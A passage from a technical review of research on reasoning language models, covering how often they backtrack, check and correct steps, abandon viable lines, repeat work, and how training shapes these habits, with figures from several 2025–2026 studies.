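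Many corrections lack some of these parts. At step 4 of the 24 example, the model rejects 32 − 8 = 24 without first expressing doubt, then opens a new branch from the targets in step 1 instead of replacing the rejected step. A model can also write that it is unsure and then carry on without changing anything.

A model's doubt about a step is some evidence that the step is wrong. On the mathematics and science questions, a separate language model judged 78.1% of the steps with a positive reflection to be correct, compared with 66.2% of those with an uncertain one and 45.6% of those with a negative one. But a model that dropped every step with a negative reflection would also discard many correct ones.

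Most checking happens before the model has a result. Lee and colleagues counted an average of 19.1 local checks and 6.1 whole-solution checks per trace. When a local check led to an explicit correction, the original step was correct 64% of the time and the replacement was correct 84% of the time. The corrections therefore reduced errors overall, even though most of the replaced steps were already correct.

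The replacements were also more useful later. The models used 20% of them to derive a correct result, compared with 5% of the original steps. Both figures depend on the automatic links between steps, which are the least reliable part of the annotation. The comparison also can't show how often the model would have reached the correct result without the correction. Still, both findings suggest that local checks improve the models' reasoning.

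### Checking a finished solution

Checks of a whole solution change much less. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line that contained a candidate result, meaning a value that would answer the question, correct or not. People who reviewed 426 of these marks accepted 94% of them. The researchers then compared each candidate with the next one in the same trace.

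In over 90% of cases, the second candidate answer repeated the first, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, a correct candidate replaced a wrong one less than 2% of the time. The text after the first candidate took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The rate of corrections is low partly because the total includes checks of results that are already correct. A model that gets the right result and then checks it five times adds five confirmations and no corrections. Kang and colleagues also found that models produce more candidates on easier problems, where there is less to fix.

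They tested what happens without these checks by training a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer. Averaged over the five problem sets, this shortened the traces by 30% and lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. On MATH-500, it cut almost half of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, which means the error rate more than doubled. The detector may have caused some of the extra errors by stopping at the wrong line. Even so, checks that nearly always confirm a result can catch a good share of the few errors that remain.

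A "first try" in this study includes everything before the first candidate, so it can contain many local checks and abandoned branches. In the 24 example, the model abandons two branches before it reaches its first result that uses all four numbers, at step 10. The importance of the first candidate is therefore compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that local corrections help.

Training seems to improve the first candidate too. Kang and colleagues cut traces off after the first candidate, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned two ordinary models on each version, using the same number of training tokens. The models trained on traces with six candidates were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on traces with one, and 3.75 of those points came from better first candidates. Including more traces in which a correct candidate replaces a wrong one made no clear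 difference. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models, raising the accuracy of their first candidates by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of later checks grew by at most 0.3 points.

### Why wrong traces backtrack more

Traces with more backtracking are usually less likely to reach a correct answer. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four reasoning models answer each question 20 times. On competition mathematics, correct traces from a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 contained an average of 95 backtracks, and wrong ones contained 352. The other three models showed a smaller gap in the same direction.

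The researchers also report that backtracks are longer in correct traces in almost every comparison, and nearly twice as long for the 32-billion-parameter model. But the method is crude. It counts words and phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", along with common words such as "but" and "however", and treats the average distance between them as the length of a backtrack. The result shows that these words are sparser in correct traces, but not how long the model stays with a new approach after switching to it.

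These averages also mix easy and hard questions. Suppose a model writes ten traces for each of two questions. On the easy question, every trace backtracks twice and nine are correct. On the hard one, every trace backtracks ten times and two are correct. Within each question, backtracking can't explain which traces succeed, because all ten have the same amount. But across all twenty traces, the correct ones average 3.5 backtracks and the wrong ones 9.1.

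Hassid and colleagues found that models used up to about three times as many tokens on the hardest third of the questions as on the easiest third. Yet among answers to the same question, shorter traces were more often correct, and choosing the shortest of the 20 instead of the longest raised accuracy by as much as 34.5 points. When the researchers compared traces of similar length, the correct ones still had fewer backtracks in nearly all groups, except for the largest model on mathematics. However, this comparison does not control for difficulty, because traces of similar length can answer questions of very different difficulty.

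Comparing answers to the same question removes this problem, but a trace with more mistakes still gives the model more to correct. Backtracking could therefore be correlated with wrong answers even if every backtrack improved the model's chances of being right, just as frequent doctor visits are correlated with poor health even if the visits help.

### The share of steps in failed branches

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, compared traces for the same question. They collected 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models, on 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. For every trace, they subtracted the question's average from each measure and from correctness, then tested whether the remainders were correlated. This kept differences in difficulty between questions from producing a correlation.

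They compared three measures. One was length. Another was the share of the text that checks, restates or rewinds earlier material without moving the solution forward, which they call review. For the third, Claude 3.7 Sonnet redrew each trace as a graph and coloured the steps that belonged to failed attempts. The failed-step fraction is then

$$\text{FSF} = \frac{\text{number of failed steps}}{\text{number of all steps}}$$

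The tree of the 24 example has eight entries, including the starting position. Four of them lie on branches that the model abandoned: 8 × 4 = 32, 32 − 8 = 24, the plan to make 3, and 7 − 4 = 3. The failed-step fraction is therefore 4/8, or 0.5. Counting the numbered lines of the trace instead would give 6/11, or about 0.55, so the measure depends somewhat on how the steps are divided. A step counts as failed if the model abandoned it, even if the step was sound. The plan to make 3, for example, counts as failed even though it could still have led to 24. A trace that reaches a wrong result without abandoning any steps scores 0.

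For most of the models, shorter traces and traces with less review more often ended in correct answers. A lower failed-step fraction was the most consistent predictor of the three and correlated with correct answers in all ten models, on both mathematics and science. In mathematics, the correlations were clearest on harder questions.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception. On mathematics, its traces with more review were more often correct, although those with more failed steps were still less often correct. A measure that counts every "wait" would combine review with failed steps.

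Feng and colleagues then tried to go beyond correlation with two tests. In the first, they generated 64 traces for each problem and picked the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On AIME 2025, this raised accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over a random pick, and it generally beat picking by length or by review. They present this as causal evidence, but choosing between finished traces doesn't alter any of them. If the failed-step fraction is a good predictor of accuracy, it would do well in this test even if failed branches were only a symptom of confusion.

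The second test is more convincing because it changes what the model reads. The researchers took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120B, found a failed branch in each, and discarded everything after it. They had the model continue from three versions of the remaining text: one with the failed branch, one without it, and one with a short summary in its place. The model wrote eight continuations for each version. The table gives the percentage of continuations that ended in a correct result.

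| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting the branch added between 8 and 14 points. Replacing it with a summary never did better than deletion, even though a summary could keep the model from repeating the failed attempt. For gpt-oss-120B's first failed branch, the summary recovered only a small part of the gain from deletion. A model can only add to its trace, so an abandoned branch stays in the text from which the model computes every later token. This test suggests that the branch continues to harm its later reasoning.

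The effect probably isn't the same size for all backtracking. Feng and colleagues edited only traces that had ended in a wrong result, so their sample likely overrepresents misleading branches. In a successful trace, a failed attempt may have ruled something out or produced a number that the model used later. Deleting a failed branch is also different from never backtracking, because a model that has gone wrong and can't delete anything may still do better by leaving the branch than by continuing it.

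### Common habits and useful ones

Training for reasoning could make some habits more common without favouring those that go with correct answers. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 15,282 traces from eight reasoning models and seven ordinary ones. All were fairly small open-weight models, and some also take images as input. The models answered questions from six benchmarks, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4o marked which of nine behaviours each trace showed.

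For a behaviour $b$, they define Behavioral Lift as

$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent})$$

If 70% of the traces with self-correction were correct and 60% of those without it were, self-correction would have a Lift of +10 points. Lift describes an association, and the researchers say that it does not measure what a behaviour causes.

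The table below shows four of the nine behaviours. Hypothesis testing means considering alternatives or separate cases, which is close to branching. Confidence is calibrated when the certainty a model expresses matches the strength of its reasoning. The first two columns give the range across the benchmarks. Lift is in points and covers the text-only models. The last column is also in points and comes from a separate test in which the reasoning model Qwen3-4B answered each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times.

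| Behaviour | Share of traces, reasoning models | Share of traces, ordinary models | Lift | Difference within a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Hypothesis testing | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expressed doubt | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Calibrated confidence | about equal | about equal | +79.6 | +30.5 |

Reasoning models correct themselves, test hypotheses and express doubt far more often than ordinary models, but these behaviours have low Lift, a measure of how well a behaviour predicts success. Calibrated confidence has a very high Lift, yet reasoning models show it no more often than ordinary models do. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that training mostly strengthens behaviours other than those that best predict success.

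The figures for calibrated confidence need some caution, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it labelled each trace. It could have called a confident trace overconfident simply because it knew the answer was wrong. Of the traces from text-only models that it labelled as calibrated, 99.6% were correct, which is suspiciously high. Nyandwi and colleagues reply, in effect, that the label doesn't simply mark correct answers, since GPT-4o rarely gave it to lucky guesses. But GPT-4o also identified the lucky guesses, so the two labels aren't independent.

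Across all questions, traces that expressed doubt were 13.9 points less likely to be correct. When traces for the same question were compared, the difference for the reasoning model was close to zero. Hard questions could explain this if they caused both doubt and wrong answers. But the two figures come from different sets of models and problems, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap between them.

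Self-correction shows the opposite pattern and looks more helpful when traces for the same question are compared. This does not necessarily contradict Feng and colleagues' result for review, because Nyandwi and colleagues record whether a trace contains any correction, while Feng and colleagues measure how much of the trace consists of review or failed attempts. A trace that fixes its one mistake will often do better than one that leaves the mistake in place, but a trace with ten failed attempts will often do worse than a trace with one, even if the model recognises all ten. MATH-500 is also fairly easy, and Feng and colleagues found mixed patterns on easier questions, where some models did better with more review.

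Self-correction should matter most when something has already gone wrong, and Nyandwi and colleagues' data fit this. Among traces with at least one failure, those with self-correction were 39 points more likely to be correct. The researchers also compared recovery rates, meaning how often a trace with at least one failure still ends in a correct result:

| Benchmark | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
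|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| VisualPuzzles (picture puzzles) | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU (academic subjects with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 (logical reasoning) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

On the first three benchmarks, reasoning models recovered two to three times as often. On MathVista and MMMU, recovery rates were about equal, and the reasoning models did better overall because they made fewer logical errors.

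Some traces count as recoveries in these figures even though the model never corrected its mistake. The list of failures includes skipping necessary steps and reaching the right answer through wrong reasoning, and a trace with the second failure has a correct answer by definition. On LogiQA2, ordinary models took shortcuts in 34.2% of traces, compared with 20.3% for reasoning models, and these shortcuts often worked. Successful shortcuts may therefore account for some of the ordinary models' apparent advantage in recovery on that benchmark.

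Larger models seem to gain less from correcting themselves. In one family of models that take images, the gain from self-correction on MathVista, reported as Lift, fell from +30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to +5.9 at 32 billion. The larger reasoning model still corrected itself in 61.3% of its responses, compared with 11.3% for the ordinary model of the same size. A stronger model probably has fewer mistakes to fix, but its training still leads it to self-correct often.

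### Where the habit comes from

DeepSeek's R1-Zero began to write "wait" and "check" more often during reinforcement learning, although the reward covered only the result and the format. Some of the model's early attempts must already have contained these behaviours. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this starting point matters using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target that changes each time. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

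They looked for four habits, all of which appear in the constructed 24 example: verification (step 4), backtracking (step 6), subgoal setting and backward chaining. Subgoal setting breaks the problem into smaller ones, such as making 6 from three of the numbers. Backward chaining works from the target back towards the starting numbers, as in the search in step 1 for products that equal 24.

The researchers gave two models of similar size the same reinforcement learning. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy on Countdown, but Llama-3.2-3B reached only about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already showed all four habits much more often than Llama. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on example traces that displayed the habits and repeated the reinforcement learning, after which Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

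When the example traces were empty or full of filler, Llama stayed at around 30% to 35%, so more room to write didn't help on its own. When the traces showed the habits but ended in wrong solutions, Llama did as well as it had with correct ones. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs the habits to be present first, because it can strengthen only what appears in successful attempts. After Llama was fine-tuned on all four habits, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common, but subgoal setting and backward chaining less common.

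These results come from two small models and one number game, where trying and rejecting combinations works especially well. Late in training, Qwen also stopped commenting on each failed combination and went straight to the next. A count of words like "wait" would have fallen even though Qwen was still searching.

Other researchers have looked for backtracking in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing each token. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) averaged the activations around passages where models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, then subtracted the average over all the text. Adding the difference to the activations while a model was writing made it backtrack more, and subtracting it made the model backtrack less. In three distilled models, the same method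 also changed how often the model expressed doubt or tested examples.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), Ward, Lin and colleagues found one such direction in a model that had not yet been trained to reason. They ran traces from a distilled reasoning model through its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and computed the direction from the base model's activations. It worked best when they used activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. The direction was similar to the one from the reasoning model, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means that two directions are identical.

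The reasoning model backtracked more when Ward and colleagues added the base model's direction to it. Adding the direction to the base model had no such effect. The direction didn't directly raise the probability of words like "wait", so it seems to represent something more general that the reasoning model had learned to respond to by backtracking. It is unclear what that is. The direction was active in much of the trace, including places with no backtracking, and some backtracks occurred without it. The researchers studied only one reasoning model and think they found only part of the mechanism.

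*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), a later study by Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, suggests that the answer depends on the type of training. The researchers built hybrids in which a base model writes the text and a reasoning model influences it at certain points. Wherever the two models would choose different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's activations to identify which of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning was due, such as checking a result. They then added a direction for that kind of reasoning to the base model's activations. If the base model already had the necessary abilities and lacked only the timing, the hybrid should come close to the reasoning model's accuracy.

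On average, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap between base model and reasoning model for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% for four distilled models. Two reasoning models were built on the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, which scored about 69% on grade-school mathematics. The hybrid for the reinforcement-learning model scored 95.5%, close to that model's own 97.2%, whereas the hybrid for the distilled model scored only 78.4%, compared with that model's 97.6%. When the researchers picked the kind of reasoning at random for two of the reinforcement-learning models, the hybrids closed only 20% to 28% of the gap.

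So reinforcement learning may mainly teach a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds or reshapes abilities. The Countdown results agree with this account of reinforcement learning. However, the evidence for reinforcement learning comes from one project's models, all built on Qwen2.5, and the researchers acknowledge that their method may be worse at finding the right directions for distilled models. They measured reasoning as a whole and gave no separate result for backtracking.

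This is compatible with Ward and colleagues' finding of a backtracking direction in the base version of a distilled model, though the two results appear to conflict. Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version. Adding directions to that base model recovered almost none of the reasoning model's advantage, and adding the backtracking direction didn't make it backtrack. The base model seems to have had a signal that could prompt backtracking, and distillation taught it to act on that signal.

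## Unresolved assumptions, abandoned lines and repeated work

Li and colleagues published an excerpt from a trace in which Qwen3-8B works on a ZebraLogic puzzle. The model assumes that Carol lives in house 4 and infers that Bob must live in house 5. A clue rules out house 5 for Bob, so the model drops the assumption. It then assumes that Carol lives in house 6. Bob has to live next door to Carol, so the model puts him in house 5, four steps after noting that this was impossible. It checks the arrangement against a different clue, finds no problem, and never corrects the mistake.

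Each of these steps follows sensibly from the one before, but together they contradict each other. In milder cases of weak global coherence, a trace contains an assumption the model never settles, a line of reasoning it drops halfway, or a result it works out twice. The 24 example has all three. In step 5 the model supposes it can make 3 from 4, 7 and 8, in step 6 it gives up after one attempt, and in step 8 it repeats the multiplication from step 2.

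Contradictions do the most damage. Li and colleagues use the term "infeasible derivation" for a step like the one about Bob, where the model derives something its established results do not permit. In about three-quarters of cases, the step breaks a constraint the model set within the previous ten steps, so "global" coherence can fail over quite short distances.

About 74% of Qwen3-8B's traces contained at least one infeasible derivation. The first later check of the step caught 5% of these derivations in ZebraLogic, 24% in the 24 game and 31% in PlanBench. The rest passed that check or were never checked. Traces with an infeasible derivation had 2.9 times the odds of a wrong result compared with traces of the same length on the same task that had none, and 4.6 times the odds when compared with traces for the same problem. Open ends and duplicates had much weaker links to wrong results.

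### Does training for correct results improve coherence?

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't directly reward a consistent trace. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) examined whether reinforcement learning improves the reasoning steps anyway. They trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on grade-school math problems from GSM8K, then used GPT-4o to translate its responses into formal logic and look for errors.

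The list of errors included false premises, such as treating a monthly salary as a yearly one, and false rules, such as adding the students who like basketball to those who like chess without subtracting those who like both. It also included arithmetic mistakes and wrongly formatted answers. Samineni and colleagues called a response coherent if it had none of these errors. They distinguished coherence from validity, which requires the whole argument to be logically sound. They could not check validity at scale.

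On problems that only the trained model solved, its responses were coherent about 85% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. On problems that both models solved, the trained model's responses were coherent up to 96% of the time, also an improvement. Samineni and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves local coherence, but that this doesn't guarantee a valid or correct solution.

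The experiment gives only weak support for this conclusion. The researchers assessed coherence only in responses with correct results and counted a problem as incoherent if the model never solved it, so the original model's 0% is true by definition. The method also can't identify coherent responses with wrong results, which would show that coherence and correctness don't always occur together.

GPT-4o's error labels were unreliable too: they were right for only 57.8% of a set of human-labelled responses. Half of those responses had no errors, so a judge that always answered "no errors" would have scored 50%. GSM8K problems also take only two to eight steps, which leaves little room for abandoned lines or contradictions between distant steps.

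*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) shows more directly how little an outcome reward constrains the trace. Fine-tuning a model on written reasoning gave an accuracy of 37.5%, and two different reinforcement learning algorithms then each raised it to about 71%. The traces stayed coherent with one algorithm but shrank during training with the other, which shows that models can reach the same accuracy with very different traces. In another run, the traces became incoherent partway through training, and then the model stopped writing them altogether while still receiving the reward for correct formatting. These observations come from reading traces rather than from a systematic count.

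*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that rewarding a model for correct answers does not ensure that its reasoning can be verified or affects its answers. It also reports that fine-tuning on examples made traces more likely to contain concrete intermediate steps and explicit calculations. Rewarding correct answers is therefore probably not enough for a developer who wants tidy traces.

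### Assumptions that the model may never settle

A model sometimes makes an assumption in its trace to test it, and the test resolves it. In a proof by contradiction, the model assumes a claim to show that it is false, as when it supposed that Carol lived in house 4 and found that this put Bob in a forbidden house. In a case-by-case search, it assumes each possibility in turn until one works. Both methods produce false statements on purpose, so a grader who marked every false step as an error would penalise good reasoning.

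Lee and colleagues looked for proof by contradiction and case-by-case search in their graphs. They labeled a step as an assumption if the model marked it as possibly untrue and later steps depended on it. An "attack" link from an assumption to a later reasoning step indicates a proof by contradiction, and a "proceed" link from one assumption to another indicates a case-by-case search. In the 1,260 traces, they found 161 patterns of contradiction and 2,514 of search, which together covered 41.9% of all assumption steps.

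It would be easy to conclude that the model left the other 58.1% unresolved, but there are several other explanations:

- The model may have confirmed the assumption.
- It may have reached a contradiction only after several steps, in which case the "attack" link could start from one of those steps instead of from the assumption.
- The assumption may have been a harmless simplification that didn't need settling.
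- The automatic annotation may have missed a link, since links were its least accurate part.

The model may not have settled the 41.9% either, because a "proceed" link shows only that one assumption led to another. In the trace about Carol, the model moves neatly from case to case but doesn't rule out a false one.

The model's own remarks help a little. As the previous section described, steps that the model doubts are less often correct than steps it endorses. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in debates. Arguments that the model endorsed tended to have higher quality scores than those it doubted, based on scores that people had given to equivalent arguments. But expressing doubt doesn't settle anything, and a model can also leave an assumption open without expressing doubt, as in step 5 of the 24 example.

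Li and colleagues' data give a more direct measure for assumptions that could still have led to a solution when the model abandoned them. Qwen3-8B never explicitly closed 84% of these in ZebraLogic and 82% in the 24 game. Closing them would have been a mistake because they were still viable, so leaving an assumption open is not always worse than settling it. The figures don't show what share of all assumptions in a trace stay open.

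### Abandoned lines

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "underthinking" for a model's tendency to drop promising lines of reasoning too early. They studied early reasoning models, including QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on difficult mathematics and science questions. On average, wrong responses contained 418% more switches between lines of reasoning than correct ones, and 225% more tokens.

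A model without a workable approach to a problem would also switch often, so Wang and colleagues tested whether the abandoned lines were promising. They gave two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 the correct answer and each line, and asked whether the line could lead to that answer. They counted a line as correct if either model was fully confident that it could. By this measure, more than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct line.

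They also defined an underthinking score for a set of $N$ wrong responses:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{T_i - C_i}{T_i}$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $C_i$ is the number up to the end of its first correct line of reasoning. If no line is correct, $C_i$ equals $T_i$ and the response adds nothing to the score. In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview correctly recognised in its first 411 tokens that two equations described ellipses. It then went through 24 more lines of reasoning and ended with a guess after 7,681 tokens. The score for this response is (7,681 − 411)/7,681, or about 0.95.

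The judges' errors alone could account for much of the 70% figure. When Wang and colleagues tested their judges on 55 lines that had ended in wrong answers, the judges wrongly approved about 18% of them. If such errors were independent, a response with six such lines would have a 70% chance of containing at least one that the judges approved. Many of the responses probably had more lines than that.

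The underthinking score also leaves out responses that reach a correct answer. In the 24 example, the model abandons a good line of reasoning at step 6 but still finds a solution, so the score would not count the abandoned line.

Li and colleagues' program, ARBOR, calculates whether a correct solution is still reachable, so it doesn't need a judge's opinion. It also distinguishes several ways a model can leave good work: abandoning a viable branch, dropping a subgoal it could still achieve, or rejecting a viable branch for a false reason. The table shows what happened after each of these failures in Qwen3-8B's traces. The second column gives the median share of the trace that the model wrote after leaving the line until it returned, or until the end if it never did. In the last column, 1 means the failure made no difference to the odds of a wrong result, after adjusting for length and task.

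| What the model does | Share of the trace spent elsewhere | How often it returns | Odds ratio for a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a viable branch | 20.8% | 22–71%, depending on the task | 1.07 |
| Drops an achievable subgoal | 46.7% | 6% | 1.24 |
| Rejects a viable branch for a false reason | 37.5% | 1.5–21%, depending on the task | 0.87 |

Li and colleagues conclude that these failures mainly waste tokens, because the model usually reaches the answer anyway. All three odds ratios are fairly close to 1, and none differed clearly from 1 when the researchers compared traces for the same problem. False rejections are especially hard to undo. In PlanBench, the model returned to only 1.5% of the branches it had wrongly rejected, compared with 22% of those it had abandoned without rejecting.

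However, the second column doesn't measure waste. In the 24 example, the model drops the plan to make 3 and never returns to it, so the last 5 of the 11 steps would count as time spent elsewhere, even though they contain the solution. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they measure what follows an event, not what it causes.

The labels are also uncertain. Experts confirmed only about a third of the abandonments ARBOR flagged. On 11 of the cards they reviewed, the experts couldn't tell from the text whether the line was still workable. After seeing the path ARBOR had tracked, they decided nine of the 11 and agreed with it on seven.

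#### When switching is right

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce underthinking by lowering the probability of words that mark a switch, such as "alternatively". This raised QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on all of their difficult test sets without retraining.

ARBOR's results suggest that the method is poorly targeted, because penalizing such words discourages many good decisions to switch and misses most of the bad ones. About half of the switches marked by these words left a dead branch, with shares across the three tasks ranging from 47% in the 24 game to 58% in ZebraLogic. Among all the switches that ARBOR detected, with or without such a word, 61% left a dead branch. The words appeared in only a quarter of the steps where the model abandoned a viable branch or subgoal.

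Discouraging a model from switching lines of reasoning could still help overall, because a few more steps in a dead end may waste only a little text, while abandoning a viable line may mean losing the solution. This might explain why Wang and colleagues' penalty improved accuracy, but neither group tested this explanation.

Li and colleagues found a more specific warning sign in the 24 game. The model tends to abandon a viable branch just after opening it, before exploring it further or assessing whether it works. In one trace, with the numbers 1, 7, 8 and 12, the model starts with 12 × 2 and tries to make 2 from 1 and 7. It computes 7 − 1 = 6, looks for something to subtract from 7 to get 2, and then switches to 12 − 8 = 4. It never tries using the 8 to make the 2, although 12 × (8 − 7 + 1) is a solution.

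A classifier that used ARBOR's record of the branch could distinguish such abandonments from similar steps where the model stayed on the branch. It ranked an abandonment above one of the similar steps 91% of the time, compared with 81% when it used only the types and positions of the preceding steps. Li and colleagues suggest applying Wang and colleagues' penalty only while the current branch has no verdict, but they have not tested this.

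#### Leaving a correct solution

A model can also move on after it has solved the problem. Of the traces that ended in a wrong result or ran out of tokens, 15% in PlanBench, 17% in ZebraLogic and 31% in the 24 game contained a complete and correct solution at some point.

In one 24 game trace with the numbers 4, 6, 10 and 11, the model finds a correct solution, (4 × 6) × (11 − 10). It confirms that the expression is valid and considers whether it has missed any other operations. Eight steps after finding the solution, it tries 11 + 10 = 21. Li and colleagues call this a post-answer attempt, which is the closest match in their scheme to what other researchers call overthinking.

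Traces that contain post-answer attempts are much less likely to be wrong (odds ratio 0.08), but this doesn't show that the attempts are harmless. A model can make such an attempt only if it already has a correct solution, and most traces with a correct solution end well. The failing traces give a better idea of the risk. In the 24 game, 62% of the failing traces that had contained a solution also had a post-answer attempt. After the attempt, 54% of these traces ended with the model committing to a wrong answer and 34% with it running out of tokens.

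In under 1% of cases, the model wrongly rejected a correct solution it already had, so it usually lost the solution by moving on to something else. In the other two tasks, only 10% to 12% of these failing traces included another attempt after an answer, so the model must have lost the solution in another way in most of them.

Stopping at the first solution isn't an obvious remedy, because the model may not detect that the solution is wrong. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its accuracy on mathematics fell. It would be better to stop once a solution passes a reliable check, which in the 24 game takes only a little arithmetic.

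### Repeated work

Reports of repetition date back to the first reasoning models. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) described overthinking in QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. Both models usually solved a mathematics problem two to four times within one response, though one response contained 13 solutions. The models tended to produce more solutions for easier problems.

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that R1 typically defines the problem, makes a first attempt to break it down and solve it, and then reworks it in a series of "reconstruction cycles". In the early cycles the model often tries something new, but in the later ones it mostly goes back over formulations it has already considered, which the researchers call rumination. They also found that each problem had a range of trace lengths that worked best, and that accuracy fell when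 traces ran longer.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. They chose puzzles because they could adjust the difficulty and check every proposed solution with a program. On easy puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found a correct solution early in its trace and then explored wrong ones. On moderately difficult puzzles, it explored wrong solutions first and found a correct one late. On the hardest puzzles, it found no correct solution and often fixated on an early mistake.

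These studies describe models from 2024 and early 2025, and their findings don't apply to all reasoning models. In a later version of their paper, Marjanović and colleagues added that Qwen3 reasons much like DeepSeek-R1, but that gpt-oss follows a very different pattern. The older studies also mostly measured repetition by counting solutions or cycles, which shows how much a model repeats itself but not whether repeating a particular step does harm.

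Li and colleagues sort repetition into four kinds. The table gives each kind's share of all tokens, its odds ratio for a wrong result, and an example from Qwen3-8B's traces.

| Kind of repetition | Example | Share of tokens | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-derivation: working out the same result again | 10 × 2 = 20, and again 115 steps later | 1.0% | 0.98 |
| Re-verification: checking a result again when nothing relevant has changed | Six checks of 8 × (1 + 1 + 1) within eleven steps | 1.2% | 0.37 |
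| Reposted subgoal: proposing a subgoal again without having made progress on it | Making 3 to multiply by 8, and again 64 steps later | 0.2% | 1.28 |
| Reuse of a rejected hypothesis | Ruling out house 1 for a person, then considering it again about 40 steps later | 1.0% | 0.66 |

Step 8 of the 24 example would count as a re-derivation. ARBOR's rules allow a model to repeat a calculation for a new purpose, but multiplying 8 by 4 again doesn't serve the new goal set in step 7, which is to make 6 from 7, 8 and 8.

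The four kinds together account for about 3% of tokens, and each burst of repetition typically takes up 0.3% to 0.4% of a trace. Only reposted subgoals raise the odds of a wrong result, and the increase is slight.

Correct traces naturally contain more re-verification, because a model that has found a correct solution has something worth checking. The low odds ratio for re-verification therefore doesn't show that checking again makes a model more accurate. The checks changed the verdict in only 0.5% of cases in ZebraLogic, 0.8% in the 24 game and 4.9% in PlanBench. When the verdict did change, the model often acted on it, closing a branch within ten steps in 38% to 71% of cases, compared with 4% to 16% when the verdict stayed the same.

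When Li and colleagues compared traces for the same problem, the odds ratio for re-derivation rose from 0.98 to 1.49, meaning that traces with a repeated derivation were more often wrong. This could be because repetition does some harm, or because a model repeats itself more when it is stuck. They also found that re-derivations in the 24 game tend to follow a stall, which is when the model has produced nothing new on the branch for three steps.

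When a model re-derives a result, the original is usually many steps back. The median distance was 29 steps in ZebraLogic, 55 in PlanBench and 70 in the 24 game, where the model had typically switched lines of reasoning 12 times in between. The wording of the result may also have changed, which makes the repetition hard to find by comparing neighbouring sentences. In another trace, for instance, the model rejects (3 × 2) × (3 + 2) = 30 and three steps later proposes (2 × 3) × (2 + 3).

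Reusing a rejected hypothesis is the only kind clearly linked to running out of tokens. The odds of running out are 1.4 times as high when it occurs. The rejection had been correct in 91% of cases in ZebraLogic and 78% in the 24 game, and the model rarely wrote that it was reopening the question.

Repetition explains little of why traces run out of tokens. Li and colleagues compared 441 unfinished traces with finished ones for the same questions. They set aside the steps that ARBOR had labelled as failures, including repetition, and counted the remaining tokens. All but 20 of the unfinished traces already had at least as many of these tokens as a typical finished trace. Steps that weren't labelled as failures but were in dead ends, where the model could no longer succeed, made up 56% of the text in unfinished traces, compared with 43% in finished ones.

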